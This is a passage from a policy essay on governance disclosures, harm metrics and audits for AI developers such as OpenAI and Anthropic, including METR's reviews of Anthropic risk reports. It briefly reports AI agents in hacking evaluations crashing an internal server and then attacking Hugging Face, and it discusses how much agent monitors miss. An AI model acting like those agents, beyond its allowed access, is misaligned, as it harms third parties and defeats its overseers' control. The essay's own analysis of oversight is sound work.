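4. whether the company could still stop or undo the decision;
5. what happened afterwards.

An independent supervisor would read the whole entry. The public would get a summary showing who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it and how it turned out. Objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely, but the name of anyone who overrode a warning would be public.

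The register has to include more than releases. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to one of the company's evaluations and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and the California Attorney General has since sued the company over it. A log of product launches would have omitted the decisions that mattered, which were to continue testing.

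Two metrics for governance decisions are the time it takes to build a model, from the start of training until it is ready for release, and the time an independent team needs to finish a review whose scope was fixed in advance. Suppose a developer builds a new model every 45 days and each review takes 60 days. A single review team falls 15 days further behind with each model, which adds up to two months after four models. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved findings that carry over into the next model "review debt". They also want each company to publish a rule on what reviewers must finish before the next step can begin.

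Neither number measures safety, because a review's length is not a reliable guide to its quality. The company can also manipulate both, for example by starting the first clock late. The wider proposal is untested too. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on fifty older mechanisms, from football refereeing to bank supervision, and concede that the theories behind those mechanisms don't establish that the measures would work. Still, they set a good standard for an answer, which must name a person, give a date and a number, and either identify a stop that somebody has used or tested or admit that nobody has done so.

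### A register entry for Mythos

Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model in spring 2026 is a useful test case, because the company is proud of the decision and has every reason to talk about it. Most of the details come from Amodei's post of October 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports the four-month delay, and the Chinese news article *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (新智元, 2026) gives the dates.

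| Field | What public sources provide | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Give the model to a few partners for cyber defence and withhold it from the public | Filled |
| Dates | Trained by February, public in June; no date for the decision | Partly filled |
| Evidence and who supplied it | Safeguards against hacking weren't ready; no test results or names tied to the decision | Partly filled |
| Objections beforehand | Nothing | Blank |
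| Who decided | Nothing | Blank |
| Who could have reversed it | Nothing | Blank |
| Condition for release | Working safeguards; no threshold | Partly filled |
| Cost | Probably much of a lead of several months; no figure | Partly filled |
| Outcome | Amodei says companies gained time to prepare | Partly filled |

Public sources fill one field completely and five in part. The three blank fields concern the people involved and would show whether Anthropic's structure had anything to do with the delay. If the trustees or the directors they chose insisted on the delay against the sales team's wishes, the structure worked. But if Amodei made the decision alone and nobody disagreed, the structure was irrelevant, and a different chief executive could have released the model in February.

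Amodei first disclosed the model's four-month delay in October, while defending his company against criticism. His account may be true, but an entry written in February would be much stronger evidence, because its author couldn't have known how the decision would turn out. It would also show whether the company had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of computing power.

The outcome field would need regular updates. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) ends its timeline of the company's previous six months in mid-June with "a White House shutdown". A complete entry would include what the government did and whether it affected the model's release.

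### The other disclosures

A good register would produce several metrics almost automatically, since anyone could count the delays and overruled objections in it. Others need separate records.

| Disclosure | What the company would publish | What would be bad news | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision register | Decisions entered, challenged beforehand and changed after a challenge | No challenge ever changes anything | Leave out awkward decisions |
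| Releases delayed or cancelled for safety | Each case with its original date, and the number of releases reviewed | None in a year of serious incidents | Set unrealistic dates and then "delay" |
| Overruled objections | The number, the written replies and who overruled them | An objection without a reply | Persuade people not to write objections down |
| Changes to the safety framework | Old and new wording, who approved it and which models it affects | A rule weakened when a model was about to break it | Move the rule to another document |
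| Directors' conflicts | Stakes in suppliers and customers, contract values and who abstained | A director votes on a contract that benefits them | Define "independent" generously |
| Executive pay tied to safety | The amount at risk and the amount lost | Full bonuses after a serious incident | Choose easy targets |
| Computing and staff for safety | Shares and totals, under a fixed definition | Both fall as models grow more capable | Relabel ordinary work as safety |
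| Internal complaints | Complaints received and upheld, days to a reply, and complainants who left | Complainants leave faster than their colleagues | Discourage complaints |

**Framework changes** are the easiest of these to check, because the documents are public. OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework, its main safety framework, at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found that the text was 17 months old in September 2026 and still didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also lacked safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, although OpenAI had already put its Astra model in that category for hacking. In August, OpenAI had announced it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

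In May, OpenAI also published a second, narrower framework to comply with California and EU law. The older one requires OpenAI to work with outside testers, while under the new one it only "may solicit and obtain input". Amodei defended changes to Anthropic's own framework by saying the company needed flexibility. He may be right, since a rule written before anyone has seen a model can turn out to be a bad one. A log of who approved each change and why would let readers judge the change and see whether the company made it with a particular model in mind.

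**Executive pay** tied to safety would probably be a weak incentive for Anthropic's co-founders. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the remainder would still be worth about $4 billion, so a safety bonus of a few million dollars would be small by comparison. Such bonuses could matter more for the managers below them who set research deadlines.

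**Shares of computing power and staff** depend heavily on definitions. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date" to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. That total was soon out of date, so 20% of it would have become a small part of OpenAI's computing power even if the company had kept the pledge. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams dissolved in about two years, starting with the one that was supposed to get the 20%. When a team is dissolved, its work may stop, or its staff may continue it elsewhere in the company. A yearly headcount with a fixed definition of safety work would show which had happened.

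**Internal complaints** are harder to interpret. A company with 5,000 employees and no complaints in a year may have no problems, or its staff may be afraid to complain. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe two Anthropic researchers who spoke out in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but stayed in his job. Hubinger's case suggests that staff can criticise Anthropic in public and keep their jobs, but outsiders can't tell whether either man raised his concerns internally first, or how the company responded.

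The most useful thing to measure is probably what happens to employees after they complain. A company could report the percentage of complainants who left within a year, alongside the annual departure rate for all staff. It could also report the share of complaints upheld and the median number of days before someone replied. If there were only a few complaints, these figures could reveal who made them, so the company should give small numbers to a regulator or auditor and include them in a public total covering several years.

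### Would people stop writing things down?

The most serious objection to a register is that it would change the behaviour it records. Executives who know that an entry could end up in court might make the decision by phone and then write an entry that leaves out any objections. The public would be misled, and the company would lose the benefit of honest notes.

The US Federal Reserve has tried something similar. In 1993 its interest rate committee agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings after about five years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared the discussions before and after the change. They found signs that less experienced members prepared better but also conformed more, and they judged the first effect to be larger. So the objection is partly right, but openness didn't ruin the discussion. The comparison is limited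 because the Fed's members had to keep meeting and voting on the record, while a company's executives can talk wherever they like.

A register also requires much less detail than a transcript. People can argue freely in private as long as the entry shows the evidence, the final objections, the reply and the name of the person who decided. Keeping objectors' names from the public removes one reason to stay silent. Directors have a legal reason to want a record, because Delaware law protects them only if their decision was informed, and an entry made at the time is good evidence that it was.

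That incentive disappears when a director overrules a serious warning, because the entry would help the other side in a lawsuit. Companies will be most tempted to leave out these entries. An auditor can catch some omissions by starting from events the company can't hide, such as releases, framework changes and serious incidents, and asking for the entry behind each one. Interviews with the staff who ran the tests would catch others, since an engineer who warned against a release will remember doing so even if the register lists no objections.

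## Metrics for effects on people

A company could test every model and record every decision honestly, yet still leave people worse off. The balancing duty extends to "those materially affected" by a PBC's conduct, but the statute doesn't define the phrase or require a company to name the people it covers. An AI developer's list would include at least six groups.

| Group | Outcome metric | Data source |
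|---|---|---|
| Adult users | Suicides, psychiatric emergencies and other serious harms linked to use, per 100,000 users and in total | Users' reports, reviews of flagged conversations, hospital and coroners' records |
| Minors | The same harms, by age band | Age checks, reports from parents and schools, hospital records |
| Workers | Changes in hiring and pay at business customers, compared with similar firms that don't use the product | Usage logs matched with payroll records |
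| Third parties harmed by agents | People and organisations whose systems an agent damaged or entered without permission, and their recovery costs | Agent logs, victims' reports |
| Authors of training data | Payment per work used, and changes in authors' income | Training-data records, licence payments, royalty statements |
| People living near data centres | Changes in household electricity bills, and air pollution at the nearest homes | Utility bills, air monitors |

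Anyone worried about an AI catastrophe would add everyone as a seventh group. Outcome metrics are useless for that group because the number of catastrophes stays at zero until it is too late to learn from it, so the safety-testing metrics have to cover that risk. Harm to the six groups in the table already happens or plausibly could at any time, and it can be counted.

### Why a report needs counts as well as percentages

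Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 1 in 100,000 of them suffers a serious harm in one year. That is 10,000 people, or 0.001% of users, which a table with one decimal place would show as 0.0%.

Readers need both the rate and the count because the two can move in opposite directions. If the company halves the rate while its user base triples, the count rises from 10,000 to 15,000. The company can then truthfully announce that its product is twice as safe, even though hospitals will see 50 percent more cases.

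Harm rates also need a breakdown by group, because an overall rate can hide a much higher rate within one group. If all 10,000 victims were among the chatbot's 50 million users under 18, the rate for minors would be 1 in 5,000, or 20 times the average.

A count of harmed users doesn't show how many the product harmed, though, because some of those users would have come to harm anyway. If 10 in 100,000 similar people suffer the same harm each year without using a chatbot, a billion users would include 100,000 cases the product didn't cause, and the 10,000 it did cause would bring the total to 110,000. A company that counted every case would overstate its responsibility elevenfold. If it counted only proven cases, such as those established in lawsuits, it might report a few dozen.

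### Attribution

The main difficulty with all these metrics is working out how much of an outcome a company caused, and this is much harder for some groups than for others.

Harm is easiest to attribute when agents harm third parties, because the logs usually record which agent did what. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models during evaluations and internal use, so the company already gathers some of the necessary data. A full count would also have to cover agents that customers run, and victims would need a way to report damage that the developer never noticed.

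AI developers can measure effects on their users more easily than companies in most industries can, because they can change the product for a random half of users and compare the two halves. Suppose a company gives a new safeguard for people in distress to a random half of its users a month before the rest, and 20% fewer people in that half end up in a reported emergency. If the numbers are large enough, the safeguard is almost certainly the reason. Deliberately withholding a safeguard that works would be hard to defend, but companies often release features in stages anyway. This method can't measure the effect of having a chatbot at all, because people who choose to use one differ from those who don't.

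Electricity bills near a data centre also rise when fuel prices rise, so a fair comparison would use households on a similar grid without a data centre. AI's effect on authors' incomes is even harder to measure. A novelist may earn less because readers turned to AI-written books, or because they disliked her last novel.

Employment is probably the hardest case, and the one people care about most.

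### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* describes RAISE US as a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI and is backed by two dozen large companies and philanthropies.

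*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates the shortfall in white-collar employment by extending its 2005–2019 trend. On that trend, white-collar employment would now be about 33.4 million, but it is about 31.9 million, or 4.5% lower. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers are failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

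Just over half of the gap is therefore growth beyond the April 2023 level that the trend predicted but that did not occur. That part depends heavily on the trend. If white-collar employment would naturally have grown a quarter of a percentage point more slowly each year since 2019, the expected figure today would be nearly 600,000 lower, and the gap would be more than a third smaller with no change in actual employment.

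Even if the whole gap is real, the estimate doesn't show that AI caused it. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a huge pandemic hiring spree may have contributed. Their more direct evidence of AI's effect is that, in industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share barely moved across the wider economy. That comparison is better evidence than a trend line, but industries that took up AI early may also have over-hired during the pandemic, and would then have cut back on beginners with or without AI. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) describes a September report that concluded AI was not the primary or sole cause of graduate unemployment.

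Even if AI did cause all of it, a benefit report from Anthropic or OpenAI would still need to state how much that company caused, which can't be worked out from the national figures. Dividing the 1.5 million by market share would assume that a dollar spent on one company's models replaces as much work as a dollar spent on another's, and nobody knows whether it does. The employers who decided not to hire presumably bear some responsibility too.

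### What a company's own data could add

AI companies can see what people use their models for, and this data would considerably reduce uncertainty about the models' effects on people. Anthropic already publishes some of this data in its Economic Index, which draws on anonymised records of Claude use.

Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, used the index to study wages and jobs in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They sorted 321 occupations by how much Claude's users did the work of each, whereas most earlier studies had asked experts which occupations AI could affect in theory. They then compared heavily exposed occupations with the rest before and after 2023. They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the exposed occupations. They estimated the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers.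 That is about $4,800 per worker, which would make more sense if the 6.7% were a drop in wages, relative to what they would otherwise have been, rather than a drop in wage growth.

This seems to conflict with the missing 1.5 million jobs, although the two studies cover different occupations and periods, and both could be right. The wage result is also open to doubt, because the method assumes that pay in exposed and unexposed occupations would have moved in parallel without AI. Edlich and Slok found the largest declines among service workers (24.3%) and the lowest-paid quarter of occupations (10.7%), and none among top earners. But low-paid workers had won unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so some slowdown was likely anyway. One company's usage is also an imperfect guide to everyone's, since Claude users may do different work from ChatGPT users.

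An AI company could do better with records that it doesn't publish:

- which businesses bought its products, and when;
- which tasks each business hands over completely, and which its staff do with the model's help;
- how many agents each business runs, and how much work they finish;
- which businesses wanted the product but had to wait for it.

The last item matters because it provides a comparison group. Suppose 500 firms got access to an agent in January and 500 similar firms got it a year later. Over that year, junior hiring fell from 100 people per firm to 80 at the early firms, and from 100 to 92 at the late firms. Both groups faced the same interest rates, so the best estimate of the agent's effect is the difference between the two declines, which is 12 fewer junior hires per firm, or 6,000 across the 500 early firms.

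The estimate would be too high if the early firms had sought early access because they already planned to hire fewer people. Allocating early access by lottery would solve that problem. The 6,000 figure would cover one company's product, which no government statistic can do, but it wouldn't be a national total because it would leave out jobs lost at competitors and jobs created by cheaper services.

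The AI company could do this without seeing its customers' payrolls by giving a statistics agency the list of businesses and dates. The agency could match the list with payroll records it already holds and publish only the totals. The company would have to commit to publication beforehand, or readers would see the result only if it was flattering.

### What people think

None of the companies publishes anything like this yet. What they offer instead is mostly opinion research and money.

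Anthropic's Public Record is the more rigorous of its two surveys. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans for it in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64% were worried about losing jobs to AI, 56% about becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation, while 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, fewer than trusted any other institution in the survey. Making the companies legally liable for harm was among the best ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity, according to 47% of respondents.

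Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 15%. YouGov weighted the sample to match the population, the national margin of error is just 0.6 percentage points, and Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly. But the figure measures fear of job loss rather than actual job losses, and another result from the survey shows how much opinions can differ from outcomes. YouGov asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of the 56% who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of the 44% who didn't worry. Those groups make up roughly 11% and 15% of all Americans, so a company that tracked only worry would miss most of the people who seem dependent on AI.

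The survey also excludes people under 16, and even a sample this large is far too small to detect rare harms. If a harm affects 1 in 100,000 people, a sample of 52,000 would include about 0.5 affected people on average, with about a 60% chance of including none.

The other survey, of the 81,000 Claude users who appear in the benefit report, used an AI interviewer and open questions. It drew vivid answers, such as one Anthropic quotes from a worker in Colombia, who said that Claude "allowed me to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks." But educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to say they had seen people's thinking skills atrophy, presumably among their students. The survey also couldn't include people who gave Claude up after a bad experience, or who lost a job to it and never used it, and its large sample doesn't correct for their absence.

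Both surveys would be useful earlier, when a company is choosing what to measure. If Americans worry most about jobs, a company that reports hours saved but not hiring has picked the wrong metric. Anthropic also says it has launched a $5 million grant programme for independent research into how AI affects users' wellbeing. That research could produce evidence about outcomes, provided the researchers get access to the company's data and can publish what they find.

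### What companies give away

Anthropic says its philanthropic commitments will dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the "public good". According to the company, its Public Benefit Fund is to hold the $70 billion stake already described, and the board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time its value rises 50% above a set baseline. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity at $112 billion, based on the offering price. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the company also matches the equity that employees pledge, and that about half of them take part.

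A decent argument for this kind of fund is that if AI puts many people out of work while making its developers rich, a fund made of the developers' shares will be worth most when people need it most. Anthropic's main example is help for workers, and it says the fund might pay particular groups directly.

So far, though, the fund has no metrics. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that Anthropic had not settled who would benefit, how transparent the fund would be or who would choose the recipients. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told them that Anthropic had announced a plan more than it had taken action. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he wouldn't get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening.

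The fund's legal form makes that evidence less likely to appear. The fund is a limited-liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it has more freedom and fewer disclosure duties than a charitable foundation. An American private foundation must pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year, which would be $3.5 billion on $70 billion. Anthropic's fund has no such minimum. Anthropic has, however, ruled out spending the shares on lobbying or political donations.

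OpenAI's giving raises similar questions. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has promised $1 billion. OpenAI has also suggested to governments a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and distribute the returns to the public.

Reports can easily confuse opinions, gifts and outcomes, so it helps to see all three for the same group. For workers, Anthropic can report an opinion (64% of Americans fear job losses) and a sum of money (it has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work). An outcome would be, for example, the share of displaced workers who, a year later, have jobs that pay at least 90% as much as their old ones. If the fund starts paying for retraining, it should publish that share for the people it helped and for similar people it didn't. It should also publish how much it paid out each year alongside the value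 of its assets.

A company's gifts also can't cancel the harms it causes. If it pays for a malaria programme and injures some of its users, its benefit report should show both in full.

### Two meanings of "material"

Companies leave many effects on people out of their reports for the legitimate reason that those effects make no difference to investors. Under American securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Accountants call this financial materiality.

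A data centre that adds $10 a month to the electricity bills of 20,000 nearby households would cost them $2.4 million a year in total. That sum is negligible for a company worth $1.5 trillion, and its securities lawyers could properly leave it out of a prospectus. But an extra $120 a year would matter to a family that struggles to pay its bills.

Impact materiality, by contrast, concerns how the company affects people and the environment. Under double materiality, a company must report any subject that is material in either sense. Delaware's balancing duty resembles double materiality because directors must consider affected people for their own sake, but the state's rules on benefit reports contain no such test.

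The European Union wrote double materiality into law with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which requires large companies to report under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards. These include separate standards on a company's own staff, workers in its value chain, affected communities, and consumers and end-users. A company judges the severity of an actual harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to remedy. For a potential harm it also considers likelihood, but severity counts for more when human rights are at stake. A company therefore could not dismiss a deadly harm just because it affects 1 in 100,000 users.

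Amendments that the EU adopted in early 2026 limit these rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, which exempts most of the companies originally due to report. Starting with the 2028 financial year, a parent company from outside the EU must report if its EU turnover exceeds €450 million and it has a subsidiary or branch there with turnover above €200 million. Anthropic and OpenAI may well have to report, depending on how much of their revenue they book in Europe.

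EFRAG, the body that drafts the EU's sustainability reporting standards, proposed a simplified version in December 2025 with 61% fewer mandatory data points. Under the proposal, which keeps double materiality, a company still has to work out which of its effects on people are material and describe what it does about them and any targets it has set.

These standards are more useful for deciding which subjects AI companies should report on than which numbers they should report. They require figures on injuries among a company's own staff, but no comparable set of outcome figures for consumers. Some of the six groups also don't fit neatly into the standards' categories. Users are consumers or end-users, and people near a data centre are an affected community. Staff at a bank that buys an AI agent are arguably workers in the developer's value chain. But a graduate the bank never hired, the kind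 of person the Burning Glass estimate is about, is not a worker at any company.

### Why one score would mislead

Because there are six groups and about a dozen metrics, somebody will want to combine the metrics into one public benefit score. Investors have tried this with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and the results are discouraging.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that six leading agencies gave to the same companies. The correlations between agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. At that average, one agency's ratings account for only about 29% of the variation in another's. Credit ratings, which also come from competing agencies, agree far more closely.

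The study divided the disagreement by its source. Differences in scope, meaning which subjects an agency includes, explained 38%. Differences in measurement explained 56%. For example, two agencies might both rate labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits. Differences in the weight given to each subject explained 6%. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found signs of a halo effect, in which an agency that rated a company well in one category tended to rate it well in others.

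If AI ratings behave like ESG ratings, agreeing on the weights in a benefit score would remove little of the disagreement over it. Agreeing on what counts as a serious harm, who counts as a user and which firms make a fair comparison would remove much more. People would probably still argue most about the weights, such as how many points authors' pay deserves compared with harm to minors. Those arguments are about values, and reasonable people will never fully settle them.

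A single score would also let a company offset one group's losses with another's gains. Suppose a developer doubles what it pays authors while emergencies among its teenage users also double. With equal weights, its score might not change, although parents would want to know about the emergencies. Publishing each metric separately, with its count, rate and comparison group, lets readers decide how to weigh the results and gives auditors definite figures to check.

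## How the disclosures could be audited

A company's disclosures about itself are much more useful with assurance, which is an independent party's conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, that they are accurate. France requires its mission-led companies to hire an independent verifier, while Delaware lets each PBC decide whether its charter or bylaws will require periodic certification by a third party.

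Suppose OpenAI reports that monitors reviewed 98% of its internal agent runs last quarter. An auditor would take the figure through five steps:

1. The company makes a claim that could turn out to be false. "We monitor our agents closely" doesn't qualify, but "monitors reviewed 98% of internal agent runs between 1 July and 30 September" does.
2. The company and the auditor fix the criteria. They have to agree on what counts as a run, and on whether a monitor that reads only the end of a run has reviewed it.
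3. The auditor gathers evidence, preferably from systems that the team responsible for the figure can't edit. Billing records for computing time, for instance, would show roughly how many runs took place.
4. The auditor decides how much confidence the evidence supports.
5. The auditor publishes an opinion, including any part of the claim that it couldn't check.

Accountants offer two main levels of confidence. Reasonable assurance takes more work and ends in a positive statement, such as "in our opinion, the figure of 98% is accurate". Limited assurance ends in a negative one, such as "we found nothing to suggest that the figure is wrong". An auditor who had barely looked could truthfully say this, so readers need to know how much work the auditor did. Auditors can also give a qualified opinion (accurate, with stated exceptions), an adverse opinion (inaccurate), or a disclaimer (they couldn't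 get enough evidence to judge).

### What an auditor could check from records

Most of the metrics proposed for AI companies combine facts that an auditor could look up with a judgment that it couldn't.

| Disclosure | Records an auditor could use | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested before internal use | Staff access logs and dated test results | Whether the tests were thorough |
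| Monitored activity | Counts of agent runs and of monitor reviews | How much the monitor misses |
| Safety incidents | Agent logs, security tickets, victims' complaints | How bad a near miss could have been |
| Decision register | Minutes, votes, emails, interviews with staff | Whether an objection got a fair answer |
| Framework changes | Archived versions and approvals | Whether the new rule is weaker |
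| Effects on hiring | Customer lists matched with payroll records | Whether the comparison firms are similar enough |
| Overall level of risk | Results of the tests behind the rating | Nearly everything else |

An auditor will find it hardest to confirm that a list of safety incidents is complete. Suppose a company had 100 incidents and reported 80. An auditor who compares those 80 with the logs will find that they are all genuine but learn nothing about the other 20. Reading logs at random won't help much either. If one run in 100,000 contains an incident, the auditor would have to read about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

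An auditor can estimate how many incidents a company missed by using capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The auditor searches for incidents with its own detector and counts how many of its finds the company had already listed. Suppose the company lists 80 incidents, the auditor finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The company had caught 40 of the auditor's 50, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. The two searches found 90 between them, so about ten remain undetected. This estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same incidents, which is likely if the auditor uses the company's detector.

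No log could confirm a judgment about risk such as "Threat modeling is sufficient", a numbered claim in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It means that the company has thought of enough of the ways in which its models could cause a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes but is hardly independent. An auditor could still check that the tests took place, that the company reported all of them, and that it didn't redefine "low" risk after seeing the results. Experts would have to judge whether those facts show that the risk is low, and they may disagree.

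### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Even competent auditors with clear numbers to check can produce false reports if the companies they audit choose and pay them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they chose and paid themselves.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 plants over two years. For those plants they made four changes:

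- They assigned the auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff re-measured a random sample of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, which the other plants kept, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some firms audited both kinds of plants at the same time and reported more truthfully on the plants that hadn't hired them, so the difference came from the terms of the job.

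The plants with reformed audits also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The effect is modest, but the limits and penalties stayed the same, so the plants were responding only to a higher chance that the regulator would learn their actual emissions. The worst polluters, whom the regulator punishes hardest, made most of the cuts.

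The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Its auditors also had advantages that auditors of AI companies lack. The law set a numerical limit, a second engineer could measure the same chimney again, and the regulator could shut a plant down.

That last advantage may matter a lot. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, describes a companion experiment in which the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of randomly chosen plants. Compliance hardly improved, because the extra visits mostly found violations too minor for the regulator to punish.

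### Financial audits after Enron

American investors learned about auditors' conflicts of interest at great expense when the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts for years. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen collapsed soon after Enron did.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A listed company's independent directors, not its managers, now hire and pay its auditor. The auditor can't sell the company most kinds of consulting and must replace the partner in charge every five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the company's chief executive or chief financial officer, the audit firm can't audit that company for a year.

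The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. It required the board to inspect the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years, and to review the files from a selection of their audits. A levy on listed companies funds these inspections, but each company still pays its own auditor.

Even this half-measure seems to have helped. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compares companies that came under oversight at different dates. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once the company was covered, as they would if they trusted the numbers more. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) studies foreign companies listed in the United States, some of them from countries that barred the inspectors. Auditors whom the board could inspect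 were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls.

These results concern trust and candour and don't show how many frauds the law prevented. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of a decade of research, found that compliance costs had fallen but that it was still unknown whether the benefits exceeded them.

The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which let it revise the files beforehand. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Anyone who designs audits for AI companies should assume that staff will move between the auditors and the companies, and that a check will lose much of its value if companies can predict it.

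### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No equivalent board inspects the people who check AI companies' claims about risk. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, does a lot of this work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, says that METR never meant to claim it had audited anything. METR's recent reviews of Anthropic come much closer to an audit and are the best public trial so far of assurance for an AI developer.

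The first 2026 review to cover automated research examined Anthropic's February risk report. The company claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry, again, is progress too fast for people to supervise. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

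METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found a series of problems with that survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had chosen it, the chance could still have been anywhere from zero to nearly a half.
- The survey's opening told staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and one table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
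- Five of the 16 first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.
- One of those five had never directly answered the question. METR called this a miscount of a missing response as a negative one.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. But it didn't think Anthropic's evidence established that conclusion. This finding is more useful than a simple pass because readers learn that the same method could fail with the next model. METR recommended adding an answer option for chances below 1%, surveying more people and wording the questions neutrally. It also expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey.

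METR began the review on 6 March and, according to its publications list, published it on 8 May, 63 days later. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it redacted nothing.

The August risk report led to two more reviews, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. As before, Anthropic could veto or redact their review but did neither. For its review of the section on automated research, METR received a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data.

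Access to the private version made a difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have found the public statement correct, because 1.97 is less than 2.

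METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Most of the team judged that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although Brinsa notes that 1.3 times or three times wouldn't have surprised them. Readers can do little to check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR published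 a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

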